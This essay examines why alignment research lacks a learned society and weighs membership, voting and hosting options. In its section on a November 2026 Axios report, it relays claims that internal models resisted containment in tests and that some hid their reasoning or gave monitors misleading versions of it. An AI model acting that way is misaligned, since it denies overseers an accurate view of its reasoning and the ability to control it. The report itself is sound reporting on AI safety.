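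## Why alignment has had no learned society

Alignment researchers have argued in public about founding a journal since 2021, but proposals for a society with members and elections are hard to find. The closest proposals are for something smaller. *Public call for interest in mathematical alignment*, a notice on the Alignment Forum, aimed to connect academics with independent researchers through conferences, seminars and job news. Its first step was a private list of interested people, who would get a few emails but have no vote. MacKinlay and Riedel (2026), in *An alignment journal coming soon*, promised an institution for the whole field, but one run by an editorial board. Navaie (2026), in *Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research*, proposed common rules of evidence that a society might well adopt, but suggested spreading them through publication venues, funders and regulators.

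People rarely explain why they did not found something, so any explanation has to rest on inference. There are seven plausible explanations, and the histories of risk analysis, cryptology, ecology and conservation biology help to test them. An explanation is weaker if another field faced the same obstacle and founded a society anyway. IASEAI is a further test, because people concerned with AI safety founded it in 2024, though not as an association for alignment.

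### Size and youth

Perhaps alignment has had no learned society because it had too few researchers or was too new. If so, other fields were probably bigger or older when they founded theirs.

*AI Safety Field Growth Analysis 2025* (McAleese, 2025) gives the best-known headcount. It uses full-time equivalents, so two half-time researchers count as one.

| Year | Technical AI safety | Policy, governance and other work | Total |
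|---|---|---|---|
| 2022 | 300 | 100 | 400 |
| 2025 | 600 | 500 | 1,100 |

These are rough figures. McAleese looked at organisations' staff pages, LinkedIn profiles and research output, then made an intuitive guess for each. One reader pointed out that every revision had raised the estimates for earlier years, and suggested that the current count might be 50% to 100% too low. McAleese replied that part of the rise came from a change of method. The new model counts an organisation's present staff in every year since its founding, which inflates the early figures.

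There is no full update for 2026. In March, Olson (2026) roughly estimated from the companies' staffing, in *Anthropic, OpenAI Talk Safety. Headcounts Don't*, that the people focused on making AI safe might fit on one transatlantic flight. That suggests a few hundred people, which is compatible with McAleese's count if most of the field works outside these companies.

Technical AI safety is also broader than alignment. *Whose Safety?* (Silva, 2026) used language models to sort 69,290 papers from ten AI conferences by title and abstract, and found 2,182 on safety. About a quarter of those were on training models to be aligned, supervising systems more capable than people, or the mathematical theory of agents. If the same share held for staff, about 150 of McAleese's 600 would be alignment researchers in a narrow sense. Many people would also count some interpretability research, which would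 raise the figure considerably.

Even 150 people are enough to start a learned society. About 50 people voted to found the Ecological Society of America, and risk analysts could find about 100 colleagues in 1979. Technical AI safety probably passed 100 people between 2016 and 2022, depending on which of McAleese's models is more accurate. If anything, the comparison understates alignment's size, because a society's members include students and part-timers, whom a count of full-time equivalents omits or counts only in part.

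The field's youth doesn't explain much either. Alignment is about 25 years old if it began with Yudkowsky's institute, or about ten if it began with *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*, a 2016 paper that, according to *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research* (2025), turned philosophers' worries into a technical agenda of five problems. Risk analysis was about ten years old when it got a society, and cryptology and conservation biology were younger when they got theirs.

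A better version of the argument is that alignment has too few experienced people. If both of McAleese's totals are right, at least 700 of the 1,100 people in 2025 had arrived within three years. Newcomers seldom start societies, and the few senior people are busy. But conservation biology also had few veterans in 1985, when Soulé and his colleagues had been organising for only seven years. They had made their reputations in older parts of biology, and alignment now has people who made theirs in older fields, such as Russell and several of the Alignment Journal's editors.

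### No agreed subject

It is hard to found a society for a subject if researchers can't agree on what the subject is. If this explains why alignment has no learned society, we would expect fields to settle their scope before they organise.

Researchers disagree about the scope of alignment. *Mind the Gap!* describes subfields that share the word but differ in motive and scope. When MacKinlay and Riedel announced their journal, one reader asked why they called its subject alignment and thought "theoretical AI safety" was a better name. That reader's own research was partly about which AI systems would be safe even without sharing human values, because they would not pursue any goal without restraint. Another reader thought the field's main questions were philosophical and wanted the journal to make room for very speculative philosophy, which the editors admitted was a hard case.

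None of this stopped the journal. MacKinlay and Riedel acknowledged that the label was contested, chose a narrow initial scope and left later changes to the editorial board. The risk analysts did much the same when they could not decide whether psychology belonged in their subject. Conservation biologists had a society seven months before Soulé published a list of their basic assumptions. Of the four older fields, only cryptology began with a fairly clear subject and a striking shared result.

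Researchers also agree on more than their arguments suggest. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) went through several rounds of comments from dozens of researchers at universities and AI companies, and from people in government and civil society. Its steering committee included Bengio, Russell and Tegmark. The drafters set out to record points of broad agreement, so the document plays down disputes, and it covers AI safety as a whole, not just alignment. Still, a group that can agree on research priorities could presumably agree on a society's statement of purpose, which is usually much vaguer.

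Disputes over scope might make a society quarrelsome or split it later. They are a poor explanation for why nobody has founded one.

### Employers

Many alignment researchers work for companies that limit what they can publish. If these limits explained the missing society, we would expect other fields with secretive employers to find it hard to organise, and company researchers to stay out of alignment's shared institutions.

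Transformer reports that from about 2022, OpenAI and DeepMind tightened control over what staff could publish as they turned more to commercial products. A former OpenAI employee described an "enormous apparatus" of policy, communications and legal staff who checked papers and blog posts. Most of the reviewers' comments were about how the work would look, and researchers avoided projects they didn't expect to pass review.

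But company researchers may be a smaller part of the field than people assume. McAleese listed 40 technical safety staff at Anthropic, 30 at Google DeepMind, 15 at OpenAI and 5 at Meta. That is 90 people, or 15% of a field of about 600. Readers thought some of these numbers were too low, and one put Google DeepMind's team at more than 40. Even if the four companies employed three times as many, they would account for only about a third of the field.

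In cryptology, researchers who could speak freely organised despite government secrecy, and they did not need the government's own cryptologists to do so. Four of the seven people on their first committee worked for companies. Alignment researchers at universities and nonprofits could likewise found a society without anyone from OpenAI.

An employer can ban staff from publishing a result without banning them from joining a society. Company employees hold eight of the fifteen posts on the NeurIPS board, and an OpenAI researcher advises the Alignment Journal. Employers might object if a society criticised them, and employees might hesitate to stand for office. But these pressures would affect how outspoken the society was more than whether it existed.

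### Urgency

Some researchers expect AI to transform the world so soon that a slow institution would hardly have time to be useful. Jacob Hilton, who runs the Alignment Research Center, told Transformer that someone who expects human-level AI to take off within two years may see writing papers as standing around. Marius Hobbhahn, the head of Apollo Research, complained that even the fastest conferences take about three months.

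Recent forecasts make this more understandable. The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, moved its predicted dates much earlier in its *Q3.5 Timelines Update* of November 2026. All its authors now think that AI able to replace the best human AI researchers will probably arrive in 2027, barring a substantial deliberate slowdown. They give a 35% to 65% chance that AI will outperform top experts at virtually every task before 2028. Others expect a longer wait. In *AI researchers debate what we should do next*, which the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel published the same month, Ege Erdil gave a median date of 2040 for full automation.

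A simple model shows how much the forecast matters. Suppose a society takes *s* years to become useful, and the chance of AI making it pointless is the same every year. If someone expects this to happen after *T* years on average, the society's expected useful life is *T* × *e*^(−*s*/*T*).

| Average wait expected | Useful life if the society takes 1 year to set up | Useful life if it needs 5 years to earn a reputation |
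|---|---|---|
| 2 years | 1.2 years | 2 months |
| 20 years | 19 years | 15.6 years |

A researcher who expects transformative AI in two years should care very little about prizes or a journal's prestige, which take a long time to build, but might still want a meeting or a collective statement. This reasoning assumes that a learned society would be pointless after the transformation, which is not obvious, since somebody might still have to judge alignment research done by AI systems.

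Societies can also start quickly. With help from a large donor, IASEAI went from its first steering committee to a conference in nine months. Risk analysts, who had no such donor, incorporated their society eleven months after their planning meeting. At IASEAI's pace, an alignment society that began in December 2026 could hold a meeting by September 2027, which would be soon enough even under the AI Futures Project's forecast.

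Conservation biologists also felt urgency. Soulé called their field a crisis discipline, and they approved a society at the same conference where they discussed it. But species disappear over decades, so a conservation biologist in 1985 could expect a society to be useful for a whole career. The comparison shows that alarm alone does not keep people from building institutions, but it is weaker evidence about people who think they have two years left.

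Short AI timelines do not fully explain why alignment has no learned society. The field also had none in 2010 or 2018, when most alignment researchers presumably expected advanced AI to take much longer. Some of the most worried people also give their time to slow institutions. Paul Christiano advises the Alignment Journal, and Forbes Australia's *'Sock puppets'* (2026) reports that he told an audience in Toronto that the risk of an AI takeover within three years was high.

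### Culture

Alignment research developed partly outside universities, and many of its researchers don't share academics' habits or respect for credentials. If this culture explains why the field has no learned society, we would expect these researchers to avoid other academic institutions too.

Many of them did. Krueger (2023), in *Publish or perish*, recounted some conversations in which he urged people to submit their work to machine learning conferences. They gave him three reasons for not doing it:

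- They could talk to each other, and everyone they wanted to talk to was already working with them.
- They didn't know how to write machine learning papers.
- They were all too busy, and nobody wanted to.

Krueger called his account stylised. He based it on only a few conversations, and it covered only people outside both universities and the large AI companies. He concluded that they lacked incentives, and that funders should therefore make grants depend on work that outsiders could read and use. He added, more cynically, that researchers who don't publish properly face less competition, because anyone who wants to enter their area has to talk to them.

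Readers disagreed about this. One objected that there was no barrier because anybody can read a forum post. Another, who had moved from neuroscience, thought public comments were far better than waiting for reviewers. But a third had shown forum posts to machine learning researchers, who had never heard of the authors and assumed that journals had good reasons for rejecting their work.

The first reason on Krueger's list matters most for a learned society. Researchers who already know everyone they want to know gain little from a body that introduces them to others. Outsiders would gain more, but they are in a worse position to found one. Transformer describes a community concentrated in London and the San Francisco Bay Area, where colleagues and funders are often also friends, housemates or partners. Alex Altair, who was recruiting for a research team, said it was much easier to take on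 someone he already knew than to vet a stranger.

Academics were suspicious in turn. Naomi Saphra, an interpretability researcher at Harvard, compared their attitude to how people feel about someone trying to recruit them to a religion. A society founded in 2015 might therefore have had trouble attracting professors even if alignment researchers had wanted them.

Shazeda Ahmed and colleagues studied the community in a 2024 ethnography, *Field-Building and the Epistemic Culture of AI Safety*. According to Navaie, they looked at its forums, forecasting platforms and prize competitions, and found close networks, shared jargon, heavy reliance on trust and reputation, and a risk that everyone would come to think alike. Trust can replace some of a society's work, since people who know an author's record may not feel they need a journal's review before trusting a paper, but it works less well for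 those outside the network.

Close networks don't usually prevent people from founding societies, however. About 50 ecologists were enough to found theirs, and the cryptologists who founded theirs kept meeting at the same conferences. Knowing one another probably helped, because a founder could gather most of the people who mattered in one room. Alignment is different because many of its leading people had no academic career to advance, so they had less use for the recognition a society gives.

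#### The 2021 argument about prestige

Some resistance to academic institutions came from concern about status. In the 2021 debate over a proposed alignment journal, one researcher argued that journals exist mainly to certify work, and that certification from an obscure journal is worth little. A paper at NeurIPS or AAAI helped both its author and the field, while one in a new journal would not and might even invite ridicule. Another commenter had heard safety researchers say that work in an existing journal on artificial general intelligence was probably not worth reading because it had appeared there.

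The first researcher thought the balance might change in one and a half to three years, and offered some rough conditions:

- The field would publish three to ten times as many papers as causal inference, a branch of statistics, did then.
- About six suitable professors would want to edit the journal.
- More than 20 excellent papers a year would fail to get into the leading venues, compared with perhaps two at the time.
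- There would be more than a 20% chance that somebody else would start a worse journal within three years.

A third commenter argued that people worried about catastrophic risk often chose a topic because academics neglected it, and would move on once it became respectable. A prestigious journal for such topics would therefore always lag behind their interests.

The prestige argument fits risk analysis quite well. Risk analysts were publishing in reports that few libraries held, so even an unknown journal was an improvement. Alignment researchers had better places to publish, at least for experimental papers. But the argument applies less to a society than to a journal, because a society needs prestige for its awards but not to hold meetings or elect a council.

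Attitudes have also changed, and a smaller share of the field now avoids academic venues. Silva counted 34 safety papers at the ten conferences in 2020, 160 in 2023 and 1,282 in 2025, when they made up 6.4% of all accepted papers. The growth doesn't prove that the people Krueger argued with changed their minds, because many of the new authors are probably students and academics who never shared the old culture. Transformer reports that applications to MATS, the fellowship for new researchers, rose about twentyfold in three years.

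### Inheritance from machine learning

New fields often copy the institutions of the fields they come from. The risk analysts, for example, wrote their society's constitution by marking up the Society of Toxicology's. Alignment researchers who trained in machine learning were used to NeurIPS and ICML, where they could publish, review and make a career without joining a society. They therefore had no such model to copy, and perhaps no reason to notice that alignment lacked a society.

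This predicts that alignment researchers would meet at machine learning conferences instead of setting up their own, and for a long time they did. *Axes for Sociotechnical Inquiry in AI Research* (2021) found that AI safety had no independent conference, but that safety workshops and panels had become regular events at NeurIPS, ICML and AAAI. Of the safety papers Silva counted, 97.1% were at machine learning and language technology conferences. The other three conferences in the count were all about ethics and society, so the count covered few other venues for technical papers. It also left out the Alignment Forum and specialist meetings such as ILIAD.

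AI ethics, like alignment, has strong links to computing. Its researchers set up specialist conferences, including AIES, under ACM and AAAI, so they got their own meetings and peer review without founding a new society. AAAI's alignment track is a smaller step in the same direction. When neighbouring fields already run large conferences, researchers can apparently get much of what they want by asking for space in them.

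The explanation that alignment inherited its form of organization from machine learning has two weaknesses. It can't account for the early years, when alignment researchers were mostly philosophers and independent writers who did not attend NeurIPS. And while it is plausible that researchers mostly followed the example of the conferences where they published, machine learning offered other models. AAAI and INNS have members and elections, so a founder could easily have copied one of their constitutions.

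### Substitutes and grants

A society collects dues and provides meetings, a journal and a place to talk. If donors already pay for these things, researchers have less reason to pay for them. If this explains why alignment has had no learned society, we would expect the older fields to have lacked such donors, and alignment researchers to respond to each new need by starting a funded project.

Membership dues would raise far less money than grants do. Transformer, whose main funder is Coefficient Giving (formerly Open Philanthropy), reports that the foundation has given more than $205 million since January 2024 to groups working on the transition to advanced AI. If all 1,100 people in McAleese's count paid AAAI's regular dues of $135, they would raise $148,500 a year.

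Grants also reduce a founder's need for members. In 1980 Robert Cumming needed them because their $30 dues helped to support the risk analysts' society, and the society's journal gave them a reason to join. Someone with Cumming's energy in alignment today can apply to a foundation, hire staff and start work without persuading several hundred colleagues to join or giving them a vote. Alignment clearly has plenty of founders, but they have started nonprofits and research groups. McAleese counted 67 active technical safety organisations in 2025, with an average of about nine staff each.

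The Alignment Journal followed this pattern. Its organisers saw a gap in expert review and raised a year's funding from donors. MacKinlay and Riedel acknowledged that their funders would naturally influence how the journal developed. They hoped for a wide range of donors in the long run, but did not propose to raise money from members.

The older fields fit this explanation fairly well. None of the four seems to have had a large donor at the start, so their founders depended on members, employers and modest help from sponsors. But a proper test would also need fields that had generous donors, and many of those may have societies too.

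Cryptology is harder to fit into this explanation. Its researchers founded an association because they had too many conferences, which suggests that having many substitutes for a society can create a need for someone to coordinate them. Alignment may be approaching that point, with reviewed papers appearing at AAAI, IASEAI and ILIAD and soon in the Alignment Journal.

The substitutes also leave gaps. In a pilot study, Navaie checked ten alignment papers and found none that cited an independent replication, an outside audit or an external test of its main claim. With only ten papers and one person coding them, the true share of papers citing one could be as high as 28%. Forum posts and fellowships have not made independent checking routine. But the explanation only requires that the substitutes remove most of the pressure for a society, not that they do everything a society could.

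IASEAI supports this account. Its founders wanted a voice with governments, which neither the Forum nor the conferences provided, so they created an association and funded it with grants. The example also shows that donor funding lets an association have members without depending on their money or votes.

### Which explanations survive

Substitutes and grants rank first among the explanations because they fit most of alignment's history, as well as the four older fields and IASEAI. They also explain why alignment has so many organisations but no society. The order of the remaining explanations is less certain.

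| Rank | Explanation | Main evidence against it | Change since 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Substitutes and grants | Cryptologists had many conferences and still wanted an association | Stronger, with a new journal that donors support |
| 2 | Inheritance from machine learning | AAAI and INNS offered a different model | Slightly weaker, as alignment now has a regular place at AAAI, which has elections |
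| 3 | Culture | Close-knit groups founded other societies | Weaker, as far more safety researchers use academic venues |
| 4 | Urgency | There was no society when forecasts were longer | Stronger, because forecasts have shortened, though IASEAI shows how fast an association can start |
| 5 | Employers | Cryptologists organised despite secrecy | Little clear change |
| 6 | No agreed subject | Risk analysts and conservation biologists did not wait for agreement | Weaker, with a settled journal scope and agreed safety priorities |
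| 7 | Size and youth | Smaller and younger fields founded societies | Weaker, as the field has kept growing |

Several of these causes probably worked together. The field's culture made researchers less interested in academic recognition, which they also needed less because grants were available. Urgency may have led the same people to choose projects that could start within weeks. The field's size could have mattered before about 2016, when there may have been only a few dozen potential members, but it doesn't explain the lack of a society now.

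Luck may also have played a part. Each of the older societies depended on a few determined people, whose work mostly benefited others. One of Krueger's readers made a similar point about publishing, which takes the author's time but mostly benefits the field. If Cumming had taken another job in 1979, risk analysts might have waited years for a society or never had one, and historians might now attribute that to causes other than luck.

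## Whether alignment would gain from a society of its own

Alignment researchers have managed without a society for about 25 years, so the case for founding one has to show that it would do something their journal, conferences and nonprofits can't. There are four main claims:

1. A society could speak for alignment researchers with a mandate from them.
2. It could investigate misconduct.
3. It could outlast any particular donor.
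4. It could open the field to outside scrutiny.

These are separate reasons, so the case could survive the failure of one or two.

### What a society could do

Nobody knows what alignment researchers think as a group. Brazilek, Woodward and Tidmarsh (2026), in *Community Polls on Alignment Controversies II*, reported that the people they talked to had very different ideas of where the alignment community stood. They polled a panel of 14 alignment researchers and then anyone who read the post. The panel included the blogger Scott Alexander and the New York University philosopher Jeff Sebo, whom a stricter definition of the field might leave out. A society would at least have a membership list, so it could report how many people it had asked and how many had answered. It would still need clearly worded questions. One reader told Brazilek and colleagues that his answers could range from strong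 agreement to strong disagreement, depending on what the terms meant.

A society could require members to agree to misconduct investigations as a condition of joining. If it found misconduct, it could retract a paper from its journal, ban the author from its conference, or expel the author and publish its reasons. It could not force anyone to hand over data, and a member under investigation could resign. Inquiries also take time and can lead to lawsuits, so a small society should probably limit itself to fabrication, plagiarism and similar offences. Even this would be an improvement, because no one in the field is now responsible for investigating misconduct.

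The claim about donors is only partly right, because members' dues could keep a society running after a donor left but could not fund everything it did. Dues of $100 from 1,000 members would cover elections, a website and some administrative help, but not paid reviewing on the scale the Alignment Journal plans. Having members also does not guarantee survival. Computer Professionals for Social Responsibility, a membership group, dissolved in 2013, and Vardi (2024), in *Is Computing a Discipline in Crisis?*, regretted that nobody had taken up its work.

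People in the field say they need outside scrutiny. Experts interviewed for *Big Picture AI Safety* (2024) commonly named insularity, too much reliance on theoretical argument and too little independent thought among the field's mistakes. The sample was not representative, but it favoured senior people, who had little reason to exaggerate these faults. A society with open meetings and published entry rules would give newcomers a way in that did not depend on knowing the right people in London or San Francisco. If existing members simply picked their friends, though, the society would formalise the field's insularity.

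### Community or association: the effective altruism argument

Effective altruists, who try to work out how to do the most good, have had a similar argument about their own movement. In *Should EA 'communities' be 'professional associations'?*, Noetel (2024) proposed replacing the movement's loose communities with professional associations. The post is about effective altruism, not alignment, although many people are involved in both.

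Noetel, who chaired Effective Altruism Australia, argued that a community has no clear membership and nobody knows who speaks for it, so outsiders judge everyone in it by the most visible people, who often have the strangest opinions. In an association, people know what they get for their dues and who has to act when a member does something wrong. Noetel's example was Sam Bankman-Fried, the cryptocurrency entrepreneur and effective altruist donor whom a jury convicted of fraud in 2023. An association could have investigated him, ended his membership and condemned him publicly. This would have come too late for his victims, but people would have known whose job it was to respond.

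Noetel's post also uses a reversal test, which asks whether effective altruists who already had professional associations, with dues, conferences and disciplinary procedures, would switch to a community with no clear membership. Noetel thought they would do so only if members were unwilling to pay enough or funders disliked the model. The test helps counter status quo bias, but it leaves out the cost of switching. Noetel guessed that setting up an association would take $5,000 to $20,000 worth of time, and called these views weakly held.

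Readers objected that effective altruism is not a profession and that an eight-week reading group is no substitute for a medical degree. One added that a professional association would not stop people from calling the movement a cult, since Scientologists have them too. The first objection is weaker for alignment, where people share a kind of work. The reader who mentioned Scientologists also saw more scope for an association of AI safety professionals.

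The most useful evidence came from Effective Altruism Germany, where about 100 members elect the board and pay no fee. Someone involved thought the arrangement encouraged openness and participation but probably did not change much of what the organisation did. An alignment society's elections might also make little difference in most years, but they would matter more if members thought their leaders had gone badly wrong.

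### A test: the Axios report of November 2026

*Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe* (Mills, 24 November 2026) reported that many employees of the two companies no longer believed their strongest internal models could be safely released. The report drew on more than two dozen sources familiar with the internal debates, who said the models had been difficult, if not impossible, to contain or control in tests, and that some models hid their reasoning or wrote a misleading version of it for the people monitoring them. Some insiders thought the problem was fixable, while others wanted the companies to stop training new models. OpenAI replied that it had adopted safety requirements that could slow its releases. Anthropic said that keeping a model internal does not make it safe and that the company might slow down or hold back.

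Two dozen sources is a lot for a news story, but a reader can't tell whether they speak for 5% of the relevant researchers or 60%. A society could have found out by holding a secret ballot. This would also have protected participants, as long as the society didn't publish results for groups so small that an employer could guess who had said what.

A society could not have checked the claim, because the companies control access to unreleased models and their staff presumably can't show confidential test results to fellow members. University researchers would have been voting on systems they had never seen, so their votes would mostly have reflected whom they trusted. The public would have learned more from a ballot of members with direct access.

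#### Whether members would have agreed

Members would probably have agreed on preparing to slow AI development but split over stopping it, judging by an open letter from July 2026. In *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), 1,171 employees of leading AI companies asked the US government to support an international effort to develop tools for deliberately pacing automated AI development. The signatories included Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, and OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki. They asked only for the means to slow down, but Leo Gao of OpenAI went further in a personal comment, writing that "to survive, we must coordinate to slow down the race".

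Employees of rival labs can agree on a statement without a society, if it is modest enough. *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*, a post by the AI writer Zvi Mowshowitz, praised the letter's wording for saying about as much as so many people would sign. It also quoted Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, who thought the signatories were "softpedaling" the danger of extinction. A society's leaders would feel the same pressure to soften a statement, perhaps more strongly, because it would be issued in the name of all members, including those who voted against it, whereas people who dislike a letter can decline to sign.

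Another limitation of the letter is that it recorded only support, whereas a ballot would have recorded votes against as well. According to a count in Mowshowitz's post, the signatories by the evening of 28 July included 9.8% of Anthropic's employees, 3.3% of OpenAI's and 1.9% of Google DeepMind's, or about 4% of the three workforces together. Nobody knows what the other 96% thought. Some may have disagreed, some may have been afraid to sign, and many don't work on research at all.

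A letter has no elected spokesperson either. ABC7's *Employees at the world's biggest AI companies are calling for a slowdown* (2026), a CNN story that the Los Angeles station republished, reported that the signatories had urged the government to slow AI development. Signatories could object to this individually, but a society's president could have corrected it on behalf of everyone. Readers might not have noticed the correction, however.

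In *Safety researchers should take a public stance*, Bagiński and Buteau (2025) argued that safety researchers at AI companies who privately favour a ban on building human-level AI should say so publicly. This is more direct than a ballot, and it lets named experts give reasons and answer questions. But people with a mortgage or a visa that depends on their employer may stay silent in public, and they could still vote in a ballot.

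A society should publish how its members are divided on questions like whether to stop training, rather than try to negotiate a common position. A government would learn more from a report that, say, 40% of members with access to the models wanted to stop than from a statement all of them could accept.

### The case against

A society might settle contested questions too early. Alignment researchers still disagree about which problems matter and which methods work, so if a society approved a syllabus or a list of safety tests, one group's opinion could become the standard and be hard to replace. But a society could adopt rules of conduct before these disagreements are resolved. According to Lawfare, professional standards tend to start as crude minimum rules against the worst practices and become more sophisticated, and this has worked in fields like medicine and law, where much depends on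 judgement. Researchers who disagree about alignment could still accept a rule against inventing data, or against reporting only the tests that a model passed. The society could hold off on setting technical standards until a large majority of members wanted them.

Another objection is that societies reward status. Well-known candidates win elections, and prizes tend to go to people who have already won some. This is true, but alignment researchers already get status from Forum scores and jobs at famous companies, and a society could choose not to award prizes.

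A new society might be more likely to have the opposite problem, that nobody cares about it. *Wither/Whither the ACM* (2026) quotes an editorial by Jim Larus, the editor-in-chief of ACM's magazine, who thinks ACM "does not advance many members’ careers" and has turned from a professional society into a publisher. Noetel also stopped taking part in Australian psychologists' associations because they offered too little in return. A specialist society might offer its members more than a general one like ACM, but its founders should know what members would get for their $100 before asking them to pay it.

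A society seems likely to take up little research time. If nine councillors each gave five hours a month, two officers each gave a day a week for 48 weeks, and 1,000 members each spent two hours a year reading and voting, the total would be about 3,300 hours a year. That is less than the working time of two full-time researchers, in a technical AI safety field of about 600. This total counts all hours equally, but the officers would probably be senior people whose time is unusually valuable. Paid administrators could take over much of their work, though not the judgement about what the society should do.

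The last objection is that large employers might capture the society. Vardi (2025), in *Computing Is Indeed a Discipline in Crisis*, blamed much of computing's trouble on the dominance of industry interests, shrinking federal research funding, and the declining appeal of academic careers. The companies that dominate computing also employ many alignment researchers, and their employees could cast most of the society's votes even if they weren't most of its members.

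### How company staff could win a vote

If a society had 1,000 members, 450 of them might work for three companies. If 40% of those 450 voted and only 20% of the other members did, company staff would cast 180 of the 290 votes, or 62%, despite being 45% of the members.

The result depends on turnout. If a third of the other members voted, they would cast 183 votes and outnumber the company staff. Turnout might well be uneven, because a company could remind its employees to vote or give them time for it, while independent researchers would have to remember on their own.

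Rules can also change the outcome, but most of them have a drawback:

| Rule | What happens with these 290 votes | Drawback |
|---|---|---|
| A third of members must vote | The vote fails, since it needs 334 | Opponents can defeat a motion by staying away |
| Motions need two-thirds | Company staff can't pass one alone, since it needs 194 votes | They can still block any motion |
| Motions need a majority in each group | Neither group can pass one alone | Either group can block |
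| Voters rank candidates for nine council seats, and 30 votes win a seat | Company staff can win six seats and the others three | Company staff still control the council |
| No company may hold more than one council seat | Company staff hold at most three of nine seats | Some good candidates can't serve |
| Members can't vote on motions about their own employer | On a motion about all three companies, the other 110 voters decide | The people who know most have no say |

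The numbers in such rules need care, because even a limit of two seats per company would let three companies hold six of nine seats. A company that mainly wants the society to keep quiet only has to block motions, which several of these rules make easier.

The example also assumes that employees vote as their companies want. If all the other voters opposed a motion, it would need 146 of the 180 company votes, or 81%, to pass. The employees in Mills's report were arguing with each other and with their executives, so that much agreement is unlikely on safety questions in a secret ballot. It is more likely on a question that affects everyone's salary or shares.

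Reasonable rules would combine secret ballots, a limit of one council seat per company, and separate vote counts for company staff and everyone else. The separate counts would let outsiders see when the two groups disagreed, without letting either group block publication of the result.

### Who could join

Who votes depends on who gets in. Consider three applicants:

- An interpretability researcher at an AI company has a doctorate and does excellent work, but the company keeps nearly all of it secret.
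- An independent theorist has no degree and has posted several useful proofs on the Alignment Forum, but has never submitted anything to a journal.
- A campaigner has a computer science degree and a paid job at a group that wants to pause AI development. The campaigner follows the research closely but has published none.

| Membership rule | Company researcher | Theorist | Campaigner |
|---|---|---|---|
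| Anyone who pays | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| A relevant degree | Yes | No | Yes |
| Peer-reviewed publications | Only if the company has allowed some | No | No |
| A paid job in AI safety | Yes | No | Probably |
| Members judge a sample of research | Yes, if the company releases some | Yes | No |

The degree rule would admit the campaigner and exclude the theorist, when a research society should do the reverse. The publication rule, which works for immunologists, would exclude some of the most capable people in alignment. Judging samples of work is better, but it takes time and lets existing members keep out people they disagree with. Members should have to give reasons for rejecting an applicant, and the applicant should be able to appeal.

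Holders of the Future of Life Institute's fellowships automatically become members of its community of researchers on AI existential safety, while professors and other researchers apply. The theorist could apply, but the campaigner probably could not. This rule is convenient for a funder, but in a self-governing society it would let a donor create voting members by awarding fellowships.

Admitting anyone who pays is the most welcoming rule, but also the easiest to exploit. If dues were $100, a company could enrol 500 more employees for $50,000. The simplest answer is two kinds of membership. Anyone could join, attend meetings and criticise the research, but only people who had shown some research of their own could vote. Campaigners could then provide some of the outside scrutiny the field needs without voting on whether the society should campaign, a question that divided ecologists and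 conservation biologists.

### Four options

A free-standing society would have the most freedom to choose its own members, publish its ballots and decide whether to include AI ethics. But it would need its own legal status, accounts and staff, and would have to persuade people to pay another set of dues. In a 2024 column, Vardi described the AI community as badly fragmented, with AAAI, the NeurIPS Foundation and the body behind another large AI conference working separately. Vardi wanted an existing society to bring people together to discuss the field's future, and a new one could make that harder.

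A section inside an existing society would need fewer resources than a new society. BayesAI-ISBA, the AI section of a statistics society called the International Society for Bayesian Analysis, has a chair, a chair-elect, a programme chair, a treasurer and a secretary. The 2026 chair, Sinead Williamson, works at Apple and has a part-time post at the University of Texas at Austin. BayesAI-ISBA shows how few officers a section needs, but it lists no earlier board, so it is too new to show how well the model works.

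AAAI would be the natural host for an alignment section, since it already has an alignment track, a code of ethics, elections and healthy finances. But AAAI's council could overrule the section or close it. Sections can also be weak. Vardi noted that ACM's special interest group on AI sponsored none of the major AI conferences or journals.

A membership could also grow out of a journal or conference. The Alignment Journal could give a vote to everyone who had published in it or reviewed for it in the past three years. They would elect a council, which would appoint the editors. Admission would depend on work already done for the Journal, so nobody would need to assess applications. If the Journal published 100 papers a year, with three authors and 2.5 reviewers each, it would gain up to 550 voters annually, although many names would repeat. But the Journal is still new, and its narrow scope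 would leave out many people who run experiments. Paid reviewers would also be voting for the council that oversaw their pay.

Having no society takes no money or effort, and it may be the right choice for someone who expects AI to take over alignment research within two years. Researchers could still organise letters and surveys, but they would have to start from scratch on each new letter and would have no one to investigate misconduct across the field.

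A section of AAAI looks like the best first step. It could use AAAI's code and would not need a large donor, and its members would work alongside AI researchers who don't share their assumptions. It might not be free to issue statements, but AAAI would have less reason to object to a survey of members, and a survey would supply much of what was missing in November. If AAAI did object, the members could leave and found their own society, as the ecologists who wanted to campaign did in 1946. They would already have a membership list and some experience of running elections.

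## Whether safety and ethics belong in one association

The founders of an alignment society would have to decide whether to admit AI ethics researchers too, as IASEAI does. The main argument for admitting them is about influence over governments, and the main argument against is about how researchers judge one another's work.

### How the fields came apart

AI safety and AI ethics both formed as research communities from the mid-2010s, but they began with different concerns. According to *Studying People to Study AI* (Bo, Aoyagui et al., 2026), safety researchers first focused on alignment, often in mathematical terms, and drew on Bostrom's and Yudkowsky's warnings about machines smarter than people.

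Ethics researchers started with systems that companies and hospitals were already using. In 2018 Joy Buolamwini and Timnit Gebru showed that commercial face-analysis software made far more mistakes with darker-skinned women than with lighter-skinned men. The next year Ziad Obermeyer and colleagues found that a health algorithm referred too few Black patients for extra care. Silva counts both among the studies that AI ethics grew from. The field's main conferences are AIES and FAccT (on fairness, accountability and transparency).

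Alignment doesn't fit neatly into either safety or ethics. *Measuring the Machine* (2026) notes that people sometimes treat it as a third camp and sometimes as part of one of the other two. The disagreement is understandable, since anyone who wants to align a system with human values has to ask whose values to use, which is an ethical question.

The harshest criticism comes from the ethics side. Silva and Serena Oduro argue that safety researchers call a harm a catastrophe or a bias depending on who suffers it rather than how severe it is. Gebru and the philosopher Émile Torres trace the safety movement's ideas about intelligence back to eugenics. A milder complaint is that worrying about unlikely disasters takes money, talent and attention away from harms people already suffer. Dani Roytburg and Beck Miller call this the distraction argument in *Mind the Gap!*.

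Some prominent people on the safety side reply that the risks are not equally serious. In a 2023 interview that Silva quotes, Max Tegmark said that "once we're all extinct, you know, all these other issues cease to even matter". The same year, when Rolling Stone asked about risks that Gebru had raised, Geoffrey Hinton called the prospect of smarter machines replacing people "a more serious threat to humanity than bias and discrimination". Roytburg and Miller also describe a complaint from engineers that ethics researchers call for justice or inclusion without saying what a developer should change.

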